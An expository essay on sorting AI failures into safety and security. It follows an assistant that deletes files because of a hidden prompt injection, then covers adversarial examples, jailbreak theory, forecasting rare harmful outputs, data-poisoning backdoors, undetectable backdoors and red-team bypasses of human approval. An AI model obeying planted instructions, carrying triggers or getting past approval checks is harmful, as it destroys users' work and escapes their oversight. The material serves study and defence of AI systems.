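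Suppose an architect asks an AI assistant to summarise a contractor's proposal. The assistant can delete files in the firm's project folder. Someone has added a line to the proposal, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to delete the older drawings, and the assistant deletes them. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them as if they came from its user.

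Suppose instead that nobody has tampered with the proposal, but it includes a checklist for the contractor's own staff with the item "delete superseded drawings". The assistant takes this as an instruction too, and the architect loses the same files. With either the planted line or the checklist, the hazard is that the assistant deletes files its user did not ask it to delete.

### Sorting by intent

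Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as whether a fault arises during development or use, and whether it arises inside or outside the system. These give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. One distinction is whether someone introduced the fault to cause harm.

In this scheme, the planted line is a malicious fault that comes from outside during use. It exploits a separate fault that dates from the assistant's development. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow. Avižienis and colleagues class a typical software vulnerability as a mistake its developers were unaware of. This weakness fits better in their class of deliberate faults without malice, because developers know about it and release assistants anyway. Such faults usually come from trade-offs, such as accepting weaker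 protection to make a product easier to use.

The checklist is a nonmalicious fault from outside, but it triggers the same weakness. Classifying the weakness separately from the outside fault shows that one repair would prevent both deletions. However, the scheme classifies only causes, so a prank that used the same weakness to make the assistant write its summary in rhyme would get the same two entries as the attack that destroyed the drawings.

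*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The list is meant for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, so it records whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access, and seven of the eleven do not. For example, someone who sends an image classifier a carefully altered picture uses only the access that any customer has.

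The list is older than assistants that manage files, and the planted line loosely fits two of its entries. In a *perturbation attack*, the attacker modifies an input to get a desired response, and in *reprogramming*, the attacker makes a system do a task it was not built for. The checklist case probably belongs under *incomplete testing*, since the assistant's developers should have tested it on documents that contain instructions for other people.

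Splitting the list by intent separates failures that can lead to the same hazard. One intentional failure is a backdoor that makes a street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The example given for one unintentional failure is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. In both cases, a car could drive through the junction without stopping. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe all six unintentional failures as compromising the "safety of the system", but describe the attacks only as compromising confidentiality, integrity or availability. An engineer who relied on these labels to decide what to include in a safety analysis would leave out the sticker attack.

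Intent can also be hard to establish. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages after learning from its conversations with the public. Siva Kumar and colleagues list this as a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Qi and colleagues put Tay in a grey area, because casual users may feed a system corrupting inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Classifying the incident by intent would require knowing what many different users meant to do.

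The best reason to sort by intent is that accidents and attacks can need different defences. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check whether the message has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption only about once in 4.3 billion times. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match, and Bob will accept it every time. To stop Eve, Alice has to calculate the checksum with a secret key that she shares with Bob.

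The keyed number also detects noise, so Alice does not need a separate defence against it. A single defence may also be enough for the architect's assistant, since a rule that only the user can order a deletion would stop both the planted line and the checklist from causing one.

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They treat prompt injection as a security breach that can cause a safety failure, and an assistant's excessive trust in what it reads as a safety flaw that attackers can exploit. The planted line therefore involves both safety and security, while the checklist involves only safety. Their definition of safety does not specify whose intentions count, even though the attacker intended the drawings to disappear and the architect and the developer did not.

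### Sorting by direction of harm

Like Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby separate safety from security by the direction of harm, but they don't require a hostile agent, so security covers any harm the environment may do to the system. Qi and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that a security failure can lead to harm that safety work aims to prevent. For example, the planted line causes a security failure when it corrupts the assistant's behaviour, and this leads to a safety failure when the assistant destroys the drawings.

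This way of sorting does not require guessing at motives. The checklist and the planted line receive the same two classifications because in both cases something in the environment misled the assistant. The disadvantage is that a lightning strike on a server also counts as a security problem. Qi and colleagues avoid this by reserving security for protection against malicious outsiders, which makes the classification depend on intent again.

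Whether a loss is classed as a safety or security matter also depends on where analysts set the system's boundary. If the system is only the assistant, the drawings are part of its environment, and their loss is a safety matter. If the system is the firm's whole computer network, it includes the drawings, and their loss is a security matter because an outsider's document damaged the system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that setting the boundary too narrowly, around just the equipment or the algorithm, is a cause of failure in complex systems. Widening it, as they advise, may make some safety problems the security team's responsibility.

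Misuse is harder to classify. When a fraudster asks a chatbot to write convincing letters, the chatbot harms people outside it, so judged by the direction of harm this is a safety problem. But when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it made criminal misuse part of the institute's core mission (Zhao, 2026, *此安全非彼安全*). The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, counts preventing nefarious use as part of safety, according to Lin and colleagues.

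Sorting by direction does help with a dispute over *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Critics point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are often too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that breaking the rule is a security failure in itself, even if the answer does little harm. They expect the potential harm to grow as models become more powerful, so it makes sense to study defences now. In STPA's terms, a useless answer may not be a hazard, so a list of hazards would give researchers no reason to study that jailbreak.

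### When a threat counts as a hazard

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system harming health, life, assets or the environment, and a threat as an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf also holds that a threat may itself count as a hazard, which fits poorly with these definitions because a threat is an event and a hazard is a condition.

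Counting threats as hazards can also make the total too high. Suppose the architect's firm expects 0.02 unrequested deletions a year from planted text and 0.03 from everything else, for a total of 0.05. If the firm's list of hazards has one entry for unrequested deletions and another for planted text, someone who adds up the entries will get 0.07, because the deletions caused by planted text are counted in both.

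Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups, with a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The entry includes no threat, and it would be the same if a saboteur had put the bias into the training data. But Khlaaf gives no rule for deciding when a threat should have its own entry. One reasonable rule would be to add an entry only if the attacker could cause a harmful condition that no existing entry describes.

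Teams that combine sources should also check how each one defines *fault* and *error*, because the definitions differ. Avižienis and colleagues say that a fault causes an error, whereas Khlaaf, following a software engineering standard, calls a fault the manifestation of an error. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the assistant's built-in weakness is a fault and its mistaken plan to delete the drawings is an error. In Khlaaf's terms, the error could be the developer's mistake and the fault the weakness that resulted from it.

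### Sorting by novelty

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, has a taxonomy of failures in *agents*, AI systems that take actions on their own to achieve a goal. The taxonomy separates new failures from existing ones. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), "novel" failures are unique to agents and have not appeared in other generative AI. "Existing" failures have appeared elsewhere but matter more in agents because they are more likely or do more damage.

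*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists ten novel and 17 existing failures and divides each group into safety and security. Four of the novel failures are safety failures, such as an organisation losing knowledge, so a failure can be novel without an attacker. The planted line is an existing security failure, because attackers had already used prompt injection against models that were not agents. The checklist is probably a case of misinterpreted instructions, which is an existing safety failure.

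Neither verdict shows whether the hazard is new. A chatbot that can only write text might follow a planted instruction and produce a misleading summary, but it cannot delete a drawing. Deletion became possible when someone connected the model to the project folder and gave it permission to delete. This new function added a hazard to an old failure. Bryan and colleagues consider prompt injection from outside material potentially the most significant failure for agents, so an "existing" failure is not necessarily less urgent.

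Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of tests on agents in use. One is *goal hijacking*, in which instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent towards another goal. Another covers visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, including text too small for people to read. The planted line could now fall into either category, depending on its wording and on whether the assistant reads the file itself or an image of the page.

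The harm in a third new category depends heavily on the surrounding system. When a simple chatbot reveals its standing instructions, the damage is mostly to its owner's reputation, but an agent that similarly reveals the names of its tools and the rules for when it must ask permission helps an attacker plan the next step.

### How standards divide the work

Safety standards have mostly left attacks to security standards. IEC 61508 requires analysts to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find such action foreseeable, they should also analyse the security threats. The standard refers them to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on that analysis.

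This wording fits both views of new hazards because the analysis covers new causes as well as new hazards, but it offers little guidance on distinguishing the two.

The car industry separates faults from attacks more sharply, with a different standard for each. ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle system, where harm means injury to people. (ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction.) ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, defines a *damage scenario* as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user, and a *threat scenario* as a potential way of compromising an asset, such as the camera's data, that would cause the damage.

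In the junction example, the damage scenario is that a motorcyclist runs into the braking car, and the threat scenario is that someone forges the camera's data. These correspond roughly to a loss and a causal scenario. The hazard, a car braking hard in a clear junction, comes between the two, and the cybersecurity standard has no separate term for it. A safety team and a security team could each describe the same attack correctly without noticing that their documents share a hazard. Damage scenarios also cover privacy and financial loss, so a leaked recording of the passengers would be a damage scenario under ISO/SAE 21434 but not a hazard under ISO 26262.

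In *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues analysed an electronic accelerator under ISO 26262, first considering only accidental faults and then adding attackers. They expected that considering attackers could reveal new hazards, but in this example they kept the same four: unintended acceleration, missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration. They explained that the accelerator has limited functions and that these hazards already cover its main physical processes.

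The ISO 26262 ratings were harder to apply to attacks. The standard rates a hazard's severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver can prevent harm). For unintended acceleration on a motorway, Lisova and colleagues gave the highest ratings for severity and exposure, but judged the car easy to control because the driver could brake, use the clutch or switch off the engine. These ratings put the hazard at level B on a scale from A to D, where D is the most demanding. An attacker might also interfere with the driver's means of control, and if the car became uncontrollable, the hazard would move to level D. Because a remote attacker could strike several cars at once, Lisova and colleagues added a severity rating above the standard's highest.

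IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019 on industrial automation, keeps safety and security separate but lists principles for coordinating them. Security measures should protect the safety functions, and neither kind of measure should weaken the other. Safety engineers then assume in their assessment that the security measures work, so they don't have to estimate how likely an attack is. But a weakness like the Jeep's open port would invalidate the assessment.

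In Zhao's example, an automated car is argued to be safe because every identified hazard has a countermeasure. An attacker can undermine this argument by getting past the check on software updates and installing an update that changes the thresholds of the car's perception system. Zhao is concerned that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A reviewer who sees only an "anquan problem" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence that the update check works.

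### What the law covers

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which will apply from 20 January 2027, covers attacks and accidents in one requirement. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand intended and unintended outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Here the attack is a cause of the hazardous situation, much as in Young and Leveson's method.

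The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the lost drawings would not qualify. A warehouse robot that reads labels would be a better example. An attacker could attach a label that tells the robot to drive at full speed through an area where people work. The manufacturer must have considered such an attack if it was reasonably foreseeable. An ordinary label that had the same effect by accident would be an unintended influence. The requirement does not cover attacks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, although these are probably the most likely to reveal an overlooked hazard.

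Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also separates accidents from attacks. One paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The next requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The checklist falls under the first paragraph and the planted line under the second.

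The architect's assistant would probably fall outside both, because the article covers only high-risk systems. A similar assistant that ranked job applicants would be covered, but the rules do not apply to it yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are used in fields such as employment, education and migration, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI built into products as a safety component will apply from 2 August 2028, and the amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component", according to the European Parliament's summary.

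The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI hazard" in another sense. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The assistant's deletion of the drawings is arguably an incident if no other copies exist, because property is harmed, but it is closer to a hazard if the firm restores them from a backup within a minute.

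In the five-state model of the car, a hazard in STPA is a state, whereas an OECD hazard would usually be an event, such as a move from one state to another. The word "circumstance" in the OECD's definition could also cover a state. The definition suits people who collect reports of near misses, but it is less useful to designers, who have to list the dangerous states before anything has happened.

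### Two deletions compared

The table gives the likely verdict of each scheme on the planted line and on the checklist.

| Scheme | Planted line | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Malicious fault from outside, exploiting a development fault | Nonmalicious fault from outside, exploiting the same development fault |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional: perturbation or reprogramming | Unintentional: incomplete testing |
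| Lin and colleagues | Security breach that causes a safety failure | Safety failure |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Security, then safety | Security, then safety |
| Khlaaf | Threat that leads to a hazard or counts as one | Accidental cause of the same hazard |
| Bryan and colleagues | Existing security failure | Existing safety failure |
| IEC 61508 | Malevolent action, if injury or damage could follow | Fault or foreseeable misuse, on the same condition |
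| ISO 26262 | Outside its scope (no vehicle) | Outside its scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Outside its scope; in a car, a threat scenario | Outside its scope, even in a car |
| Machinery Regulation | Outside its scope (no machine) | Outside its scope |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Attack, if the system is high-risk | Error or inconsistency, if the system is high-risk |
| OECD | Incident if the files are lost, hazard if they nearly are | The same |

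None of these classifications depends on whether the assistant could have reached the same state before the attack. If it could always delete files without asking, the hazard has existed since the firm connected it to the folder, and the planted line is only one more cause. But if the designers had required the architect to approve every deletion, and had relied on this to rule out unrequested ones, an attacker whose text got past the approval step would seem to have made the hazard newly reachable.

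That depends on the attacker's method. In Microsoft's year of tests, bypassing human approval was the failure testers exploited most consistently. One method relied on people tiring of requests and approving them without much thought. An architect who has approved 40 harmless requests that morning could just as easily approve the deletion that the checklist prompted. In that case, the approval step had never ruled out the hazard, and the designers had overlooked an ordinary way it could occur.

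## Attacks on AI models through inputs and through training

The line planted in the contractor's proposal worked because the architect's assistant already tended to follow instructions in whatever it read. An attacker can exploit such a tendency through a model's inputs or create a new one during training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists *evasion*, *data poisoning* and *model poisoning* as separate types of attack. Evasion changes only an input, data poisoning changes the training data, and model poisoning changes the model itself. Because evasion does not change the model, it should lead only to states the model could already reach. Attacks on training do change the model, so they are more likely to add a hazard.

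### Errors close to a clear picture

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often in a way people can't see, so that a model gets it wrong. Many researchers were surprised that such small changes were enough. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples follow from the mistakes the same models make on pictures with random noise.

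A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Adding noise changes every number by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$, and a model will misread some share $\mu$ of the noisy copies. Suppose the misread pictures fill a half-space, which means that they all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

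$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$.

The formula works because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a picture across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If it crosses the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ away, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and pixel values that run from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.23.

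The noise itself is much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39, because it also moves the picture in 150,527 directions that bring it no closer to the boundary. An attacker who moves the picture only in the useful direction finds an error about 170 times nearer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

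Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers by searching for the nearest error to each picture. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one picture of a panda, the classifier mistook one in 1,000 noisy copies for a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. Another search found an image only 0.024 away that the classifier labeled an indri, a kind of lemur. The formula therefore predicts the rough scale of the distance better than its exact value.

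Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, a theorem about bell curves in many dimensions guarantees that at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. To raise that limit from 0.23 to 1, designers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about one in $10^{23}$. Error rates in 2019 were far higher than that. A classifier that Ford and colleagues trained on small pictures with noise of size 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its training pictures but only 77.5% of new ones.

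On this account, the attack finds errors that random noise already reveals, and the attacker only makes them happen every time. The hazard is that the classifier misreads a clear picture. The attacker's exact picture would never arise by chance, which is true of any exact picture, but many different pictures would have the same effect, and noise sometimes produces one of them.

### What later work changed

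Ford and colleagues explained how far away the errors are, but not what the attacker changes in the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, which are patterns that help to predict what a picture shows, but that small changes can destroy and people cannot make sense of. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. An attacker who adds it to a picture of a dog gives the model what is normally good evidence for a cat.

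*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial pictures classified ordinary pictures well, so the attacker's changes must have contained useful information. When the researchers removed non-robust features from the training data, the networks became harder to attack but less accurate. Some of the weakness therefore comes from features that also make the networks accurate.

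Other attacks exploit what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular trained model that match no pattern in the data. Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and changing some disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports controlled tests of this idea. The share of attacks that also worked on a second model rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. The tests also showed that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but is not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) states that no explanation is widely accepted, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*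 (2026) still describes the reasons adversarial examples persist as mysterious.

Resistance to attacks does not always go with resistance to random noise. Ford and colleagues found that special training made a model for handwritten digits better at resisting small attacks but no better at handling noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes a simple linear model in which resisting almost all random changes hardly reduces accuracy when there are many dimensions, while resisting the worst change still does. A model could therefore pass almost any test with random noise and remain open to attack. Random noise could still trigger its errors, but too rarely for a test to find them.

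*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains how the half-space formula also applies to a defence called *randomized smoothing*. The defender classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most frequent answer. If 99% of the copies at noise level $\sigma = 0.1$ get the same label, no change to the picture shorter than 0.23 can alter the result. The formula gives this limit because, of all the models that would label 99% of the copies alike, the half-space is the one whose answer an attacker can overturn with the smallest change.

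This guarantee covers only changes whose total length is small. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 picture and changes each number there by 0.5 makes a change with a length of about 19, far above the limit of 0.23.

### How a prompt brings out a rare behaviour

Nobody can change a word by 0.0006, but a prompt can greatly change what a language model is likely to write next. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of two components,

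$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+ .$$

It is as if each text came from one of two writers, a hostile one ($P_-$) with probability $\alpha$ or a polite one ($P_+$). The prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds on the hostile writer are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

A prompt therefore gives the hostile component more weight in the reply when the hostile writer would be much more likely than the other writer to produce it. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence typical of the hostile writer multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta}$ on average, where $\beta$ measures how easy the two writers are to tell apart. For models in Meta's Llama family, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20.

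With the lowest values, 18 and 5, the odds of the hostile writer start at about 1 to 66 million, and each sentence multiplies them by 148. The odds reach about 1 to 20 after three sentences, 7 to 1 after four and 1,100 to 1 after five.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They prove that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

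sentences brings the model's average score within $\varepsilon$ of the hostile component's level or below it. Because the formula contains only the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the hostile component 1,000 times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences to that length when $\beta = 5$. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best adds about one sentence. Standing instructions to behave well help more, since the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length.

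The researchers tried this on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They estimated that about three sentences would turn it from agreeable to disagreeable, and the actual number was close. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Nobody can extract the hostile component from a real model, so they used a separately trained disagreeable model in its place.

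Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was five times smaller in a model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that a prompt can bring it out more quickly.

Their theorem requires the weight $\alpha$ to be above zero and the two components to stay distinguishable as the prompt grows. It covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long plan. Within those limits, the prompt raises the weight of a behaviour the model already had, much as forged camera data triggers a car's existing ability to brake.

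### A threshold for "already present"

That conclusion would follow for almost any output, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Suppose a user pastes a stranger's 16-digit card number into a prompt and tells the model to repeat it. The chance that 16 random digits would match the card is one in $10^{16}$, but with the prompt, the chance that the model writes the number is nearly 1. If this counts as raising the weight of a behaviour already present, even though the number came from the user, then nothing a model writes could count as new.

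The claim needs a threshold for when a behaviour counts as already present. One possible threshold is that ordinary use would produce the behaviour at least once, on average, while the model is deployed. A popular model that answers a billion queries a day for three years answers roughly $10^{12}$ queries in total.

This rough illustration treats $\alpha$ as the chance that an ordinary query brings out the bad behaviour. At the highest value in Wolf and colleagues' range, one in 66 million, the behaviour would appear about 15,000 times in a trillion queries. At the lowest, one in $10^{13}$, the expected number is about 0.1, so it would probably never appear. With $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula for the attacker's prompt gives five sentences at the highest value and seven at the lowest. A behaviour can therefore be so rare that it would probably never appear by accident, yet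 be almost as easy for an attacker to bring out as a much more common one.

The threshold makes a safer model look open to more new hazards, because more of its bad behaviours are too rare to count as already present. A test based on the size of the jump in likelihood has the same effect. A threshold is more useful for recording which behaviours a developer decided to ignore because they would hardly ever occur. If a prompt reliably produces one of those behaviours, that decision no longer holds, whether or not anyone calls the hazard new.

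The threshold should also depend on the harm. A company might accept a rude answer every day but want less than a one in 1,000 chance that its model ever gives working instructions for a nerve agent.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

To apply a threshold, a developer has to estimate probabilities too small to appear in an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A query that a model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to a larger number of queries.

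Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the tenth worst $10^{-6}$. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly equivalent to the worst of 100, so testing ten times as many queries shrinks the exponent of the worst by a third, from −6 to −4. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent often keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. If so, the worst of 10,000 queries should have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of −1.8, or 1 in 60. Their method fits a line through the ten highest probabilities instead of using only two.

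They tested it by asking several Claude models from 2024 for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

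Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method also works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a developer might write for a sales or medical assistant, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers note that a model's choices in such a quiz may differ from what it does in a real task.

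Many small probabilities can also add up to a large one under the repetition formula. In the tests on dangerous substances, the overall risk was sometimes high even though no single query was likely to succeed.

The forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers adapt their queries to the model, and the researchers did not test the forecasts against such attackers. They also did not forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The alternative is to search directly for a prompt that causes the behaviour. Such a search can miss the prompts that cause it, or find one too rare ever to come up in practice.

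Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by brute force requires sampling a great many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which needs fewer. The tester steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering. If the steering made an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimation method, whose results could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

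A developer with such a forecast can estimate how often a behaviour will occur, not just whether it can. If the forecast predicts that ordinary users will get dozens of dangerous answers a year, an attacker who gets one has made a known problem more frequent.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a *token*, in its training documents. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual text more probable. If a rare phrase in the documents is always followed by nonsense, the model learns to produce nonsense after that phrase. This learned response is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Ordinary documents do not contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor, and the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent.

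*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs far fewer poisoned documents than earlier studies assumed. Those studies assumed that the attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger with gibberish.

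At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, yet the backdoor worked about as well. An attacker therefore does not need to poison more documents as models grow, and larger collections of training text offer more places to hide them.

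Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. How often the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the backdoor.

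All these backdoors were simple, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor learned from poisoned documents would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their results therefore do not show whether such a backdoor would still work in a finished product.

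The backdoor adds a link between the trigger phrase and the behaviour. This addition is less obvious because the models could already write German, and even a clean model has a tiny chance of writing gibberish. But nothing in the clean documents connected this phrase with German or gibberish, whereas emergent misalignment probably brought out something the model had already learned. Any description of the hazard has to mention the trigger, so it is an added hazard for the trained model.

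Such a link can also form without an attacker. A faulty website might print the same footer above garbled text on 250 pages, and a model could presumably learn to connect the two. An analyst who studies the developer's whole training process would therefore count "the model learns an unwanted trigger" as a state the model could reach before any attack. The developer can list this state and search the training data for phrases that always come before strange text, without knowing whether anyone put them there on purpose.

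### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor much better than one who only contributes documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier. For a fee, it tells applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the bank approves the loan.

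The researchers prove that such a backdoor is possible in any classifier if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If there is one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it works exactly like the original. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ, and seeing signed inputs does not help anyone forge a new one.

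This proof covers a tester who can only try inputs and look at the answers. Someone who inspects the model's inner workings might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain simple models that combine many randomly chosen features. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, and even a tester with all the parameters and the training data cannot efficiently tell the resulting model from one without a backdoor. This second proof does not extend to large language models. The backdoors it covers are also easier to copy, because anyone who has seen one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others.

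If a valid signature has 256 bits and only one value works for each application, a random string is valid with a probability of about $10^{-77}$, and the expected number of accidental approvals through the backdoor in $10^{12}$ applications is $10^{-65}$. No reasonable threshold would count this behaviour as already present, and it depends entirely on a part that the attacker built in. A forecast based on the worst ordinary queries would not reveal it either, since applications without a signature get exactly the answers the original model would have given.

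The proof also limits what tests for adversarial examples can establish. Even if a training method produced models with no adversarial examples, a dishonest company could supply a model in which every input has one, and no efficient test could tell it from the honest version. Only the holder of the key could find these adversarial examples, whereas anyone can search for ordinary ones.

A defender can interfere with a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, works if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and more noise also makes the model less accurate. Further training is less reliable, because the company that builds the network can design it so that the usual training adjustments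 do not change it.

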